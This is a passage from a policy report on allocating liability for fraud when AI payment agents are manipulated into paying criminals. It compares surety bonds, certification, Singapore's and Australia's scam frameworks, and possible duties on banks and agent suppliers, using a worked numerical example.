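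One participant suggested that states license AI providers and require surety bonds, guarantees that would pay claims when a provider could not. But the association says a money transmitter needs about two years and $1 million or more to obtain licences in 49 states. A bond whose size rises with the value of the payments an agent makes would burden a start-up less.

Another option is to copy the American system for disputing credit reports. Customers could demand the data behind an agent's decision, and the supplier would have to investigate. The association warns that such a process is slow and could expose trade secrets, but both problems would be smaller in the invoice case, where the customer would need only the record of one payment. This option would not by itself change who is liable for the loss, but it would help more victims prove their claims, so the responsible firms would pay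 a larger share of the losses.

An industry body could also certify agents, as the card industry does with chip cards. Certification would work best with a liability shift that made whoever accepted an uncertified agent bear the loss. The participants recognised that firms might write the standards to suit themselves. Consumer representatives on the body would help, as would a rule that certification never removes a customer's right to a refund.

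Some participants suggested that regulators may be unable to induce the best behaviour by shifting liability. The record of chip cards in American shops lends this view some support, as does the worked example, where a shift from none of the loss to half of it changes nothing. But the example also shows why a bigger shift might work, and British firms did invest in new controls when they faced new liability for scams.

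### Paying for a broken duty: Singapore and Australia

For some scams, Singapore and Australia have no general refund, and a firm compensates the victim only if it broke a duty.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework took effect in December 2024. It covers phishing, in which a criminal imitates a legitimate organisation, gets the customer to enter login details on a fake site and uses them to make payments. The banks' duties form a list:

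- block high-risk actions, such as adding payees, for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token
- send real-time alerts about those activations, other high-risk actions and outgoing payments
- run a reporting line at all hours and give customers a switch that freezes the account
- watch for accounts that someone is emptying rapidly, a duty that followed in June 2025

Telecoms companies have duties to block fraudulent text messages. If the bank broke a duty, it bears the whole loss. If the bank complied and the telecoms company did not, the telecoms company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss but can still take the dispute to an independent body. This framework does not cover the invoice case, because nobody tricked the householder into revealing a login.

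Australia's Parliament passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. The law requires firms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and to report and respond to them. The government decides which industries the law covers, and planned to begin with banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms. Codes for each industry add detail. Fines for the worst breaches can exceed A$50 million. A victim can claim compensation from a firm that broke its duties, first through the firm's complaints process and then through an outside dispute scheme. Several firms may share the compensation, which suits fraud that involves more than one firm.

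The Australian standard of "reasonable steps" resembles the test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under that test, it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. In the worked example, the control costs £50,000 and prevents £72,000 of fraud, so leaving it out would be unreasonable. Singapore's list gives firms more certainty, but somebody has to decide in advance which precautions belong on it.

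A duty can be a strong incentive. Suppose the control in the example is on the list. A bank would buy it for £50,000 because otherwise it would have to pay for all 100 frauds, or £90,000. Customers would bear the £18,000 from the 20 frauds that still succeed. But once the bank complies, it has no financial reason to do anything more. If a new check costing £5,000 would stop 10 of those 20 frauds, a bank that bears all losses would buy it to avoid £9,000 in losses. A bank under the duty scheme would wait until the regulator added the check to the list, which usually takes much longer than the afternoon criminals need to change their hidden text.

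Victims also struggle to prove a breach when they cannot see the bank's systems, and they get nothing if every firm met its duties. Requiring each firm to prove that it met its duties would address the first problem. A small charge on every agent payment could cover victims when no firm was at fault. In the example, spreading £18,000 over a million payments adds 1.8p to each.

#### Duties that would suit agents

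Some of Singapore's duties would be easy to adapt to agents. A waiting period could begin when a customer connects a new agent, and a freeze switch could cut off the agent without closing the account. Real-time alerts would need to change, because an agent that reads the customer's messages may read an alert that the customer never sees. The limit on emptying accounts would do little, since £900 is rarely most of someone's balance.

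| Possible duty | Who would owe it | Effect in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each payee with a list the customer approved, using ordinary software outside the AI model | The firm that runs the agent | Stops the payment in variants A and B |
| Ask the customer about new payees through a channel the agent cannot answer | The customer's bank | Gives the householder a chance to refuse in variants A and B |
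| Identify the agent to the bank and pass on the limits of its permission | The agent's supplier | Lets the bank distinguish software from the householder in variant B |
| Stop and ask when an invoice shows more than one account | The firm that runs the agent | Prevents the mistake in variant D |
| Investigate new accounts that receive payments from many unrelated customers | The receiving bank | Makes it harder to reuse the criminal's account |

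The third duty depends on a standard that the UK lacks. Mills notes that the UK has no register of firms that operate agents, so a bank cannot reliably tell a genuine agent from an impersonator. The other four duties need no new infrastructure. For outside agents, the order in which firms pay for a loss could follow Singapore's but start with the supplier. The householder's bank could still pay the refund first and then collect from the supplier, so the householder would not have to find out which firm was at fault.

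### The proposals compared

The table applies the invented numbers to each proposal. It assumes the £50,000 control, a £900 fraud like the one in the invoice case, and a claim from every victim.

| Proposal | Who bears the £900 | Would the customer's bank buy the control? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, with American law as it probably stands | The customer in variant B; the bank in variant A | Not in variant B |
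| FCA guidance alone | Whoever bears it under present UK law | Only where it expects to pay most refunds |
| Staged authorisation | The agent's deployer, if the mandate excludes the payment | Yes in variant A; in variant B the decision probably moves to the supplier |
| Default rule for new payees | The customer's bank, unless the customer approved the account | Yes, or it asks the customer, which may be cheaper |
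| UK scheme extended to every manipulated agent | £400 each for the two banks and £100 for the customer | No, though the receiving bank may act |
| Duties on the Singapore model | The firm that broke a duty, otherwise the customer | Yes, if the control is on the list |

The default payee rule and the duty model would both lead banks to buy the control. Under the payee rule, the bank pays for frauds that the control misses unless the customer approved the account, so it keeps looking for something better, whereas under the duty model the customer pays for those frauds once the bank has complied. A regulator could combine the two for outside agents by making the bank refund the customer and letting it recover the money from a supplier that broke a listed duty. The bank would then bear the loss when the supplier had complied or could not pay. This would give it a reason to admit well-built agents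 from solvent firms and refuse the others, unless it had already decided to keep out every agent that might move its deposits.
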